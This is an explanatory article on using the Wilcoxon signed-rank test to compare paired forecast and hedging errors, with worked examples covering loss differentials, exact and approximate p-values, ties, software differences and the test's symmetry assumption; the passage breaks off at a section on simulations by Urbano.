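# The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing forecast and hedging errors

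## Paired errors, losses and the comparison of two models

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a statistical test for paired measurements. Frank Wilcoxon, a chemist and statistician, published it in 1945, and forecasters have used it to compare methods since at least 1989, when *The utilization of the Wilcoxon test to compare forecasting methods* appeared. To compare two models that forecast the same quantity on the same occasions, the analyst calculates how much worse one model did than the other on each occasion. The test then measures how easily chance alone could have produced differences this lopsided.

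A test of this kind is necessary because one model will come out ahead in any particular stretch of years, even if the two are equally good in the long run. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bonds. These figures alone don't show whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

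Analysts usually make such comparisons out of sample. They fit each model on data up to a cutoff date and score only its forecasts for later dates, so that the score does not reflect how well the model reproduces the data it was fitted to. Often they then move the cutoff forward one step at a time, and they may refit the models as new observations arrive. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe this as a rolling origin. The result is one realised value and one forecast per model for each date.

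### Errors, losses and loss differentials

An error is the realised value minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. If a model forecasts 21 and the outcome is 20, the error is −1. A loss measures how bad an error is, whatever its direction. The two common choices are the absolute error and the squared error. An error of −3 has an absolute loss of 3 and a squared loss of 9.

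The choice of loss can change which model looks better, even before any test. Suppose a shop sells none of a product on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four. A model that always forecasts 0 has a mean absolute error of 2, and a model that always forecasts 2 has a mean absolute error of 2.4, so the forecast of zero scores better even though it is useless. The mean squared errors are 10 and 6, which reverses the order. Squared loss favours forecasts near the mean of the outcomes and absolute loss favours forecasts near the median, which is why Hewamalage and colleagues prefer squared errors for series that consist mostly of zeros. They also note that squaring gives outliers more weight, which may or may not suit the user. Diebold and Lopez (1995) argue in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that the right loss depends on the decision the forecast serves.

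The loss differential is model B's loss minus model A's loss on the same occasion. A positive value favours A. (Many papers subtract the other way round, Diebold's among them, so it pays to check the sign before reading a result.) Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, has a five-year example small enough to check by hand. With his two forecasters relabelled A and B, the absolute errors and their differentials are:

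| Year | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Loss differential (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 1.18 | 1.50 | 0.32 |

### Why the errors are paired

Year 2 was hard for both forecasters and year 5 was easy for both. This is typical, because anything nobody foresaw in a given year affects both errors. In *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, DelSole and Tippett (2016) write of climate models that "different forecasts tend to bust for the same event".

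Subtracting within each year removes most of this shared part. In the table, the absolute errors across the five years have a standard deviation of 1.26 for A and 1.43 for B, while the differentials have a standard deviation of only 0.43. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Here the two variances add up to 3.65, but the covariance is large enough that the differentials have a variance of only 0.19. An analyst who treated the ten numbers as two unrelated samples would therefore be trying to detect a gap of 0.32 against about twenty times as much variance as the differentials have.

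Climate forecasters have widely compared models using tests that ignore the fact that the forecasts are scored against the same observations. DelSole and Tippett's *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014) showed that familiar tests of this kind are biased towards finding no difference, and that the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. In *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, DelSole (2018) concluded that some real improvements to models may have gone undetected as a result. The 2014 paper reviews four tests as suitable for forecasts of a common period, including the signed-rank test.

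### Null hypothesis, p-value, false positive and power

A test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference, which here means that A and B are equally accurate. One standard way to make this precise is that the expected loss differential is zero. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), tests that hypothesis while allowing for correlation over time. The signed-rank test has a slightly different null hypothesis, which involves the symmetry of the differentials.

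The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The simplest test treats each year as a coin toss. Forecaster A had the smaller error in four years out of five. If the forecasters are equally good and the years are independent, the tosses are fair, and five tosses give at least four heads or at least four tails in 12 of the 32 possible sequences, so the p-value is 37.5%. This is the sign test, which DelSole and Tippett use to compare forecasts.

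Döhrn uses the sizes of the differences, which a count of wins ignores. If the two forecasters are equally good, the labels A and B on each year's errors are arbitrary. Swapping the labels in a year reverses the sign of that year's differential, so five years give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible arrangements. The observed differentials add up to 1.6. Only two other arrangements favour A more. In one, all five years favour A, for a total of 2.2, and in the other, only the smallest differential, 0.2, counts against A, for a total of 1.8. So 3 of the 32 arrangements, or 9.4%, show an advantage for A at least as large as the observed one. This is a one-sided p-value, since it counts only results that favour A. An analyst with no prior reason to back either forecaster should also count the mirror images, which doubles the p-value to 18.8%.

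Neither figure is the probability that the forecasters are equally good. Both are calculated on the assumption that they are.

By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive. If the test's assumptions hold, a 5% threshold keeps the rate of false positives at or below 5%. A test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability that it detects one.

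The test can have low power in short records. With five years, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, which occurs when one forecaster wins every year. The test therefore has no power at the 5% level, however much better A is. Döhrn's example could not have been significant in a two-sided test, so its lack of significance is no evidence that the two forecasters are equally good. With six years, the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/64, about 3.1%.

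Döhrn also measured power by simulation. He drew two sets of errors from the same normal distribution and added a constant to one of them to create a real difference. He repeated this 1,000 times for records of 8 to 14 years and counted how often each test detected the difference. Power was higher with longer records and lower with more volatile errors. The label-swapping test had more power with absolute errors than with squared ones, and both versions had more power than the Diebold-Mariano test.

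### The trap of raw signed errors

Since the errors come in pairs, it is tempting to subtract them as they are and run the test on the result. This does not work. Write *y* for the realised value and *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> for the two forecasts. Then

*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub> = (*y* − *f*<sub>A</sub>) − (*y* − *f*<sub>B</sub>) = *f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>.

Subtracting one model's signed error from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between the two forecasts. An analyst could therefore run the test before the outcomes are known and get the same p-value, so the p-value cannot show which model is more accurate. The test detects whether one model tends to forecast higher than the other.

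In the following made-up record, model A's forecast is always about 1 too high and model B's always about 1 too low.

| Day | Realised | Forecast A | Forecast B | Error A | Error B | Error A − error B | Absolute-loss differential (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 21 | 19 | −0.7 | 1.3 | −2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20.9 | 22 | 20 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 20 | 18 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.0 |
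| 4 | 21.6 | 23 | 21 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 24 | 22 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 21.1 | 22 | 20 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 19.5 | 21 | 19 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 18.4 | 19 | 17 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 20 | 18 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 22 | 20 | −1.3 | 0.7 | −2 | −0.6 |

The two models are equally accurate, each with a mean absolute error of 1 and a mean squared error of 1.11. Their loss differentials cancel exactly, so a signed-rank test on the differentials gives a p-value of 1. The ten differences between the raw errors, however, all have the same sign. Only 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns are that extreme, so the same test on these differences gives a p-value of about 0.002. Interpreting this result as a test of accuracy would lead to the false conclusion that one model is significantly more accurate than the other.

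Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, work out the same algebra for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. The difference between two models' mean signed errors equals the mean difference between their predictions, whereas the part of the accuracy gap due to bias is the difference between the squares of their mean errors. In the table, the mean errors are −1 and +1, which differ by 2 but have equal squares.

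A test on raw errors can also miss a real difference in accuracy. The mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean, as Diebold and Lopez show, and a test on raw errors does not detect a difference in variance. The software documentation in DataZooDE's *Forecast Model Comparison* gives an example with 200 simulated errors for each of two models, drawn from normal distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3.5 for one model and 5.0 for the other. The Diebold-Mariano test on squared losses gives a p-value of 0.004, while a permutation test on the raw errors gives 0.597. A signed-rank test on the raw errors would do no better, because the difference between two such errors is as likely to be +*x* as −*x*. It would reject only at its false positive rate, however many observations there were.

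The raw differences are suitable for testing whether two methods have different biases. *A multi-method approach to radial-velocity measurement for single-object spectra* (2014), a paper on measuring the speeds of stars, uses separate paired tests on the signed errors for a difference in bias and on their absolute values for a difference in total error.

This mistake is easy to make because *e* can stand for either a loss or a signed error. For example, *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* (2026) defines the paired difference as *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub> across datasets. If *e* is a summary such as the mean absolute error on a dataset, this is a loss differential, which is fine. But a reader who applies the formula to signed daily errors will get the results in the table above.

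### Hedging errors and model tournaments

A hedging error is the profit or loss that remains after a trader offsets a position's risk with other trades. When two models hedge the same position over the same historical period, their errors are paired, as forecast errors are, but constructing hedging errors takes more care.

In a model tournament, several models forecast the same series or hedge the same positions, and the analyst compares them two at a time. Among *k* models there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 models give 10 pairs, 10 give 45 and 20 give 190. Döhrn compared eight forecasters of US growth and five of German growth, which gave 28 and 10 pairs for each test he tried. Some analysts run fewer tests. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, runs signed-rank tests only between the best model in each group of series and its rivals. With 20 models, that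 would mean 19 tests instead of 190.

The 5% threshold applies to each test separately. If all 20 models were equally good, 190 tests at that threshold would produce nine or ten false positives on average. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore call for a correction whenever tests designed for two forecasts are used to compare more than two.

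## How the signed-rank test turns paired losses into a p-value

Döhrn's label-swapping test adds up the loss differentials. The signed-rank test follows the same logic but first replaces each differential with its rank by absolute size. Wilcoxon (1945) proposed this test for paired data in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, along with a test for unpaired data that is now called the rank-sum test.

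### Ranking the differentials

Suppose that two models forecast the same quantity for ten days, with these absolute errors:

| Day | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Loss differential (B − A) | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 8 |
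| 7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 2 |

The −0.5 on day 9 is the smallest differential in absolute value, so it gets rank 1, and the 1.7 on day 8 is the largest, so it gets rank 10. The statistic W+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differentials, 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 52. W− is the sum for the negative ones, 1 + 2 = 3. The two always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten days, so either one determines the other.

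The sizes of the differences affect the result only through their order. If B had missed by 170 more than A on day 8 instead of 1.7 more, the rank would still be 10 and the result would not change. The order does depend on the loss function, and squaring these errors would change it.

### The exact p-value

As in Döhrn's test, each differential is equally likely to be positive or negative under the null hypothesis. If the days are independent, ten days give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of these patterns at least as lopsided as the observed one.

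W−, the sum of the ranks with a negative sign, is 3 or less in five sign patterns: no negative signs, a negative sign on rank 1, 2 or 3 alone, or negative signs on ranks 1 and 2 alone. Reversing every sign in these patterns gives five more, which favor B as strongly as the first five favor A. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/1,024, or about 0.0098, and an analyst using a 5% threshold would conclude that A is more accurate.

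This calculation uses only the number of days and the value of W−. Diebold and Lopez note that the null distribution is the same for any symmetric distribution of the differentials. One printed table therefore works for every data set of a given length, provided that no differential is zero and no two have the same absolute value.

Listing the patterns by hand soon becomes impractical, and for 50 days there are more than 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Computers use a recursion instead. Let *u*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) be the number of ways to choose some of the ranks 1 to *n* so that they add up to *t*. Each choice either leaves out the largest rank, *n*, in which case the smaller ranks must add up to *t*, or includes it, in which case they must add up to *t* − *n*. So

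*u*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = *u*<sub>n−1</sub>(*t*) + *u*<sub>n−1</sub>(*t* − *n*),

starting from *u*<sub>0</sub>(0) = 1, with every other starting value equal to 0. The first few rows are:

| Number of days | *t* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

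The last entry, for example, is *u*<sub>4</sub>(5) + *u*<sub>4</sub>(0) = 2 + 1 = 3. A column stops changing once *n* reaches *t*, because a rank larger than the total cannot be part of it. The counts for totals of 0 to 3 are therefore also 1, 1, 1 and 2 for ten days, which gives the five patterns found above. With 50 days, the computer tracks only 1,276 possible totals.

### The sign test on the same days

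The sign test, which only counts wins, dates back to at least 1710. That year, John Arbuthnot noted that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years, and he calculated how improbable this would be if boys and girls were equally likely.

The sign test uses only the number of wins, and model A wins on eight of the ten days. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of wins, 45 have exactly eight for A, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. Doubling the total of 56 to include the sequences in which B wins at least eight gives a p-value of 112/1,024, or about 0.109, which is not significant. The signed-rank test also uses the margins, and its p-value is about eleven times smaller because B's two wins were by the smallest of the ten.

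This extra information usually makes the signed-rank test more powerful than the sign test. When the differentials are normally distributed, the sign test needs about 1.5 times as many observations in large samples to achieve the same power. The sign test can be more powerful when extreme differentials are common, and it does not need the symmetry assumption.

### The smallest possible p-value

Only two of the 2<sup>n</sup> sign patterns are clean sweeps, one for each model, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2<sup>n</sup>. Five pairs therefore cannot reach the 5% level, as in Döhrn's test. From seven days on, a result can be significant without a sweep:

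| Number of days | Smallest possible p-value | Largest W− (or W+) that is significant at 5% | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 0.0313 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.0156 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 5 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 8 | 4.9% |

The values in the last column are below 5% because the p-value can take only certain values. With six days, for example, the two smallest possible p-values are 0.031 and 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only 3.1% of the time. The p-value can fall below 1% only with at least eight days, and below 0.1% only with at least eleven.

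### The normal approximation

For long records, software often replaces the exact distribution with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance. Both are easy to derive. Under the null hypothesis, rank *r* adds *r* to W+ with probability one half and 0 otherwise, which gives it a mean contribution of *r*/2 and a variance of *r*²/4. Adding these up over the ranks 1 to *n* gives

mean = *n*(*n* + 1)/4 and variance = *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24.

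For the ten days, the mean is 27.5 and the variance is 96.25, so the standard deviation is 9.81. The W+ of 52 is (52 − 27.5)/9.81 = 2.50 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0125. Many programs also apply a continuity correction, which moves W+ half a unit towards the mean because W+ takes only whole values while the normal curve is continuous. The corrected p-value is 0.0144. The exact p-value is 0.0098, so the correction makes the approximation worse here.

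The normal approximation is much better for moderate p-values. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, applies the test to Wilcoxon's 1945 data on 15 pairs of corn plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. W− is 24, the exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximation gives 0.0409.

Errors in the tails matter more when analysts use very strict thresholds. In *Errors in wilcox family functions* (2024), Lakshman told the developers of the statistical language R that its approximate p-values were badly distorted there. He proposed an Edgeworth expansion, which adds terms to correct for how the true distribution's shape differs from the normal curve. For the ten days, the first such term reduces the approximate p-value from 0.0144 to 0.0103. According to *R 4.6.1 is released* (Dalgaard, 2026), R added the option in version 4.6.0 but left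 a factor out of the calculation, and the developers restored it in version 4.6.1.

With ten days, there is no reason to approximate the p-value. Lakshman found that R's functions for the exact distribution hang at around 1,000 observations, but an exact p-value is usually feasible for smaller samples.

### Days on which the models tie

A loss differential of zero has no sign. Zeros are common in model comparisons because two models can make identical forecasts, for instance when both forecast zero sales or use yesterday's value. Different forecasts can also have equal losses, such as 19 and 21 when the outcome is 20.

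Wilcoxon later recommended dropping the zeros and running the test on the remaining days. John Pratt (1959), in *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures*, showed that this can lead to a paradox. His example has thirteen values: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. If these are loss differentials, the models tied on the first day, A won on the next eleven, and B won on the last by the largest margin. Pratt instead includes the zero in the ranking, where it takes rank 1, and then leaves that rank out of both sums, so the remaining ranks are 2 to 13 instead of 1 to 12.

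The table compares the two treatments of the tie with the results if either model had won the first day by 1. The p-values are one-sided and test whether A is better.

| First day | W− | Sign patterns at least as favourable to A | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins by 1 | 13 | 88 of 8,192 | 1.07% |
| Tie, Pratt's method | 13 | 49 of 4,096 | 1.20% |
| B wins by 1 | 14 | 109 of 8,192 | 1.33% |
| Tie, day dropped | 12 | 70 of 4,096 | 1.71% |

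A tie should count for A less than a win and more than a loss, as it does under Pratt's method. Dropping the tied day instead makes the evidence for A weaker than if A had lost that day. At a threshold of 1.5%, A would then be significantly better if it had lost the first day, but not if it had tied.

Despite the paradox, neither method is always more powerful. Conover (1973) found situations that favour each in *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, offers both methods and finds it intuitive that "data should not be ignored". Course notes from the University of Minnesota defend dropping zeros because a difference of zero should carry no weight, but say that "it still seems like cheating" to discard data that favour the null hypothesis.

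Under either method, only the days with a non-zero differential have signs to flip. If two models make identical forecasts on 95 days out of 100 and A has the lower loss on the other five, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, the same as with only five days of data.

### Differentials of the same size

Nonzero differentials can also be equal in size, which often happens when forecasts and outcomes are rounded. Tied differentials are usually each given the average of the ranks they would occupy, called a midrank. In Döhrn's five-year example, the differentials are 0.4, 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The two values of 0.4 would occupy ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5. The five ranks are then 3.5, 5, 2, 3.5 and 1, so W+ = 13 and W− = 2.

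The standard tables are no longer exact with midranks, but the same reasoning applies to the observed ranks, with their signs flipped in every possible way. Three of the 32 patterns have a W− of 2 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 6/32, or 18.8%. Döhrn's own test, which used the differentials without ranking them, happens to give the same p-value. An online textbook chapter, *Rank based tests*, prints all 32 patterns for another set of five numbers with the same W+ of 13, so readers can check the count.

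Ignoring the effect of ties on the null distribution usually has a limited effect on the p-value. For a 12-pair example with tied ranks, the Minnesota notes give a one-sided p-value of 0.0386 from the standard distribution and 0.0335 from the correct one. With ties or Pratt's zeros, the normal approximation uses a mean equal to half the sum of the ranks still in use and a variance equal to a quarter of the sum of their squares.

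Midranks can also give a p-value that differs from the one every way of breaking the ties would give. In another of Pratt's examples, the values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. The four ones each get rank 2.5, and the one-sided p-value is 14/128, or 10.9%. If tiny changes to the data separated the four ones, they would get ranks 1 to 4, and the p-value would be 19/128, or 14.8%, whatever their order.

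### Why programs give different answers

Software defaults for these choices differ. SciPy drops zeros. It calculates an exact p-value for up to 50 pairs, or up to 13 if there are ties or zeros, and otherwise uses the normal approximation without a continuity correction. The manual for R 4.6.0, R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, describes exact p-values for fewer than 50 values, with or without ties. Earlier versions of R switched to the normal approximation when there were ties. JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2020) describes an adjustment for zeros based on Pratt's method. The documentation for the Java library Hipparchus, *Class WilcoxonSignedRankTest*, describes a test that drops zeros and calculates exact p-values for at most 30 pairs.

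An example in the manual for Stata's *signrank* command shows how much this matters for one small data set. It compares the mileage of 12 cars with and without a fuel additive. One difference is zero and several others are tied. Applying each program's rules to these 12 differences gives:

| Rules | Zeros | Calculation | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | dropped | exact | 0.0469 |
| R 4.6 | Pratt's method | exact | 0.0479 |
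| Stata | Pratt's method | normal approximation | 0.0485 |
| R before 4.6 | dropped | normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.0490 |

All four p-values fall just below 5%, so they lead to the same conclusion. For the two models that differ on only five days out of 100, the conclusion depends on the method. Because the record has more than 50 days, SciPy's rules call for the normal approximation, which gives 0.043 after the zeros are dropped, while the exact p-value is 0.0625. Pratt's method with the normal approximation is even further from the exact value, at about 0.025. According to its manual, R 4.7.0, which is in development, uses Pratt's treatment of zeros for approximate p-values. An analyst with many zeros should count the non-zero differentials and, if there are few, request an exact calculation.

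Programs also report different statistics. For the ten days above, SciPy's two-sided test returns 3, the smaller of W+ and W−, while Hipparchus returns 52, the larger. R returns the sum of the positive ranks, which is 52 or 3 depending on the order of subtraction. Unless the user sets `paired = TRUE`, R treats two columns of numbers as unpaired and runs the rank-sum test instead.

### Rounding errors that break ties

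Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so differentials that should be equal may differ in the sixteenth digit or so. Most calculations are unaffected, but ranking gives unequal values different ranks, however small the gap between them. Suppose the outcome is 0.3, forecast A is 0.2 and forecast B is 0.4. Both absolute errors are 0.1, but in double-precision arithmetic B's comes out larger by about 0.00000000000000006, so the test counts a tie as a win for A.

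In an example from the SciPy documentation, three of the four paired differences have an absolute value of 0.05. If the program does the subtraction, rounding error makes it rank these three as if they were different, and the one-sided p-value is 0.5625. With the correct differences, the p-value is 0.5.

Floating-point rounding can produce a significant result when the null hypothesis holds exactly. Koncevičius (2019), in *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test*, gave R eight pairs that each differ by exactly 0.1 and tested whether the typical difference is 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 should have left only zeros, with nothing to rank. But rounding put seven of the eight differences slightly below 0.1, and R returned a p-value of 0.0147.

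GraphPad's *Wilcoxon test with fractional data can give the wrong P value* describes the same bug in Prism, since fixed, and cites a 2003 article that found it in SAS. In May 2026 the R Project (2026) changed the default in its development version so that the test compares sizes to seven significant digits, but version 4.6 still compares them at full precision unless the user sets the `digits.rank` option. The remedy in any program is to calculate the loss differentials, round them to slightly more decimal places than the data have, and run the test on the rounded values.

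## What the test assumes and which hypothesis it tests

The p-values in the previous section are correct only if the signs of the loss differentials behave like fair coin tosses. Two models can be equally accurate in at least three senses, and whether the signs behave this way depends on which sense is meant.

### Exchangeability, symmetry and equal mean loss

The strictest meaning is exchangeability, which holds if swapping the labels A and B leaves the joint distribution of their losses unchanged. For example, a day on which A loses 0.4 and B loses 3.1 is then as likely as a day on which A loses 3.1 and B loses 0.4.

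A weaker condition is symmetry, which means that a loss differential of +*x* is as likely as one of −*x*. The weakest of the three is equal mean loss, which requires only that the differentials average zero in the long run. The Diebold-Mariano test uses equal mean loss as its null hypothesis.

Exchangeability implies symmetry. Swapping the labels turns the differential *D* into −*D*, so if the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, *D* and −*D* must have the same distribution. If the errors themselves are exchangeable, this holds for any loss function, because applying the same function to both errors preserves exchangeability. Losses are usually skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, but the skew cancels in the difference. Symmetry also implies that *D* has a mean of zero, if the mean exists, because *D* and −*D* must have the same mean.

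The reverse implications fail. Suppose B misses by exactly 1 every day, while A is exactly right on half the days and misses by 2 on the other half. The absolute-loss differentials are +1 and −1 with equal probability, so they are symmetric about zero even though the two models' errors have different distributions. With squared losses, the differentials become +1 and −3, which average −1 and so are not symmetric about zero.

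The sign-flipping calculation requires only that the daily differentials are independent and each is symmetric about zero. Their distributions can differ from day to day, so calm and turbulent days can alternate. The R Project's manual accordingly defines the null hypothesis as symmetry about a stated value, which is zero by default.

Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use the name "signed-rank test" for two different tests that share one statistic. One assumes nothing and tests whether the distribution is symmetric about zero, while the other assumes symmetry and tests whether the centre is zero. An analyst who reads a small p-value as "A is more accurate" is using the second test, and needs a reason to believe the distribution is symmetric.

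### W+ as a count of pairs of days

To see what happens without symmetry, it helps to write W+ in another way. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, use the four differences −2, −1, 4 and 5. The two positive ones have ranks 3 and 4, so W+ is 7. Adding each difference to itself and to every other one gives ten sums:

| | −2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
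|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | −4 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| **−1** | | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| **4** | | | 8 | 9 |
| **5** | | | | 10 |

Seven of the sums are positive, which is the same as W+. The sum of two numbers takes the sign of the one with the larger absolute value. A positive difference of rank *r* is the larger member of *r* − 1 pairs and is also paired with itself, so it accounts for *r* positive sums. Adding these counts over all the positive differences gives W+.

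W+ is therefore the number of pairs of days, including each day paired with itself, whose differentials have a positive sum. If *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are the differentials of two independent days, its expected value is

E(W+) = *n* P(*D*<sub>1</sub> > 0) + ½*n*(*n* − 1) P(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> > 0).

With 50 days, the first term covers 50 pairs and the second covers 1,225. So unless the record is very short, W+ essentially measures how often two days' differentials have a positive sum. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same split to show that the test actually concerns whether the median of *D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> is zero.

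Half of that median is the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two independent draws. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator of the pseudomedian is the median of all the pairwise averages in the data. R reports it when the user sets `conf.int = TRUE`. For the ten-day record in the previous section, 52 of the 55 pairwise sums are positive, which matches the W+ of 52. The estimated pseudomedian is 1.2, while the mean differential is 0.94 and the median is 1.25.

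The mean, median and pseudomedian of a symmetric distribution are equal whenever the mean exists, so it does not matter which one the analyst has in mind.

### Equal mean losses that the test almost always rejects

Suppose that on any given day A's loss is lower than B's by 1 with probability 0.9 and higher by 9 with probability 0.1. The differential is then +1 or −9, and we add a tiny random amount to each value to avoid ties. The mean differential is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so neither model is better on average.

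The differences on two days have a positive sum only if both days are good for A, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 under symmetry. For a record of 50 days, the expected W+ is 50 × 0.9 + 1,225 × 0.81 = 1,037. Under the null hypothesis, W+ has a mean of 637.5 and a standard deviation of 103.6, so the expected z-score is about 3.9, above the 1.96 needed for significance at 5%. The test rejects the null hypothesis in A's favour whenever the record has nine or fewer bad days, which happens in 97.5% of records.

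The usual alternative is the paired t-test, which uses the mean differential directly. Its statistic is

*t* = mean differential / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differentials. The p-value comes from Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails to allow for the uncertainty in *s*. In the ten-day record, *t* is 3.32 and the p-value is about 0.009, close to the 0.0098 of the signed-rank test.

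When one day in ten brings a loss of 9, the t-test's false positive rate with 50 days is about 12% instead of 5%, mostly because some records contain at most two bad days, which makes A look both better and steadier than it is. With 500 days the rate falls to about 6%. The signed-rank test gets worse with more data. With 500 days its expected z-score is 12 and it rejects practically always, because the gap between 0.81 and 0.5 stays the same while the noise around it shrinks.

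### The test does not measure the median either

The signed-rank test is not generally a test of the median, although textbooks often describe it as one, because the median can differ from the pseudomedian. Both are +1 in the example above, but suppose the differential is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. The mean is then 0 and the median is +2, but the sum of two days' differentials is positive with a probability of only 0.36. The pseudomedian is −0.5, the average of +2 and −3.

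A typical record of 100 days has 60 differentials of about +2 and 40 of about −3, again slightly blurred. Three tests give three different results:

| Test | What it uses | Value | p-value | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | mean differential | 0 | 1 | neither |
| Sign test | days on which A wins | 60 of 100 | 0.057 | A |
| Signed-rank test | pairs of days with a positive sum | 1,830 of 5,050 | 0.017 | B |

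Model A has the smaller loss on most days, the two models have the same mean loss, and B is significantly better by the signed-rank test. These results are all correct and do not conflict, because each concerns a different quantity.

The test isn't quite a test of the pseudomedian, either, because the null distribution of W+ has the right spread only under symmetry. Suppose that the differential is +1 with probability 0.707 and −9 otherwise. Since 0.707 squared is 0.5, two days are as likely to have a positive sum as a negative one, and a test of the pseudomedian should reject 5% of the time. In long records, the signed-rank test rejects about 8% of the time, because the number of pairs with a positive sum varies more than the standard formula allows. Its power stays at about 8% however long the record, although B's mean loss is lower by 1.9.

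Ammous and colleagues correct the spread by estimating the variance of the pair count from the data, then compare the result with the normal curve. In long records, the corrected test has the right false positive rate for the hypothesis that the pseudomedian is zero. It still doesn't test the mean, and it would reject just as reliably in the example with nine days of +1 for every day of −9, where the mean is zero.

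According to the university lecture notes *Sign-Rank Test*, without symmetry the uncorrected test is neither asymptotically exact nor consistent for the mean or the median. So its false positive rate need not approach 5% as the record grows, and its power to detect a real difference need not approach 100%.

### Urbano's simulations

How much this matters depends on how asymmetric real differentials are. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, studied this question in information retrieval, where researchers evaluate search engines by scoring two systems on the same set of search topics. The data are therefore paired in the same way as forecast losses. In surveys of the field's main conferences, about a quarter of papers use the signed-rank test and about 65% use the t-test.

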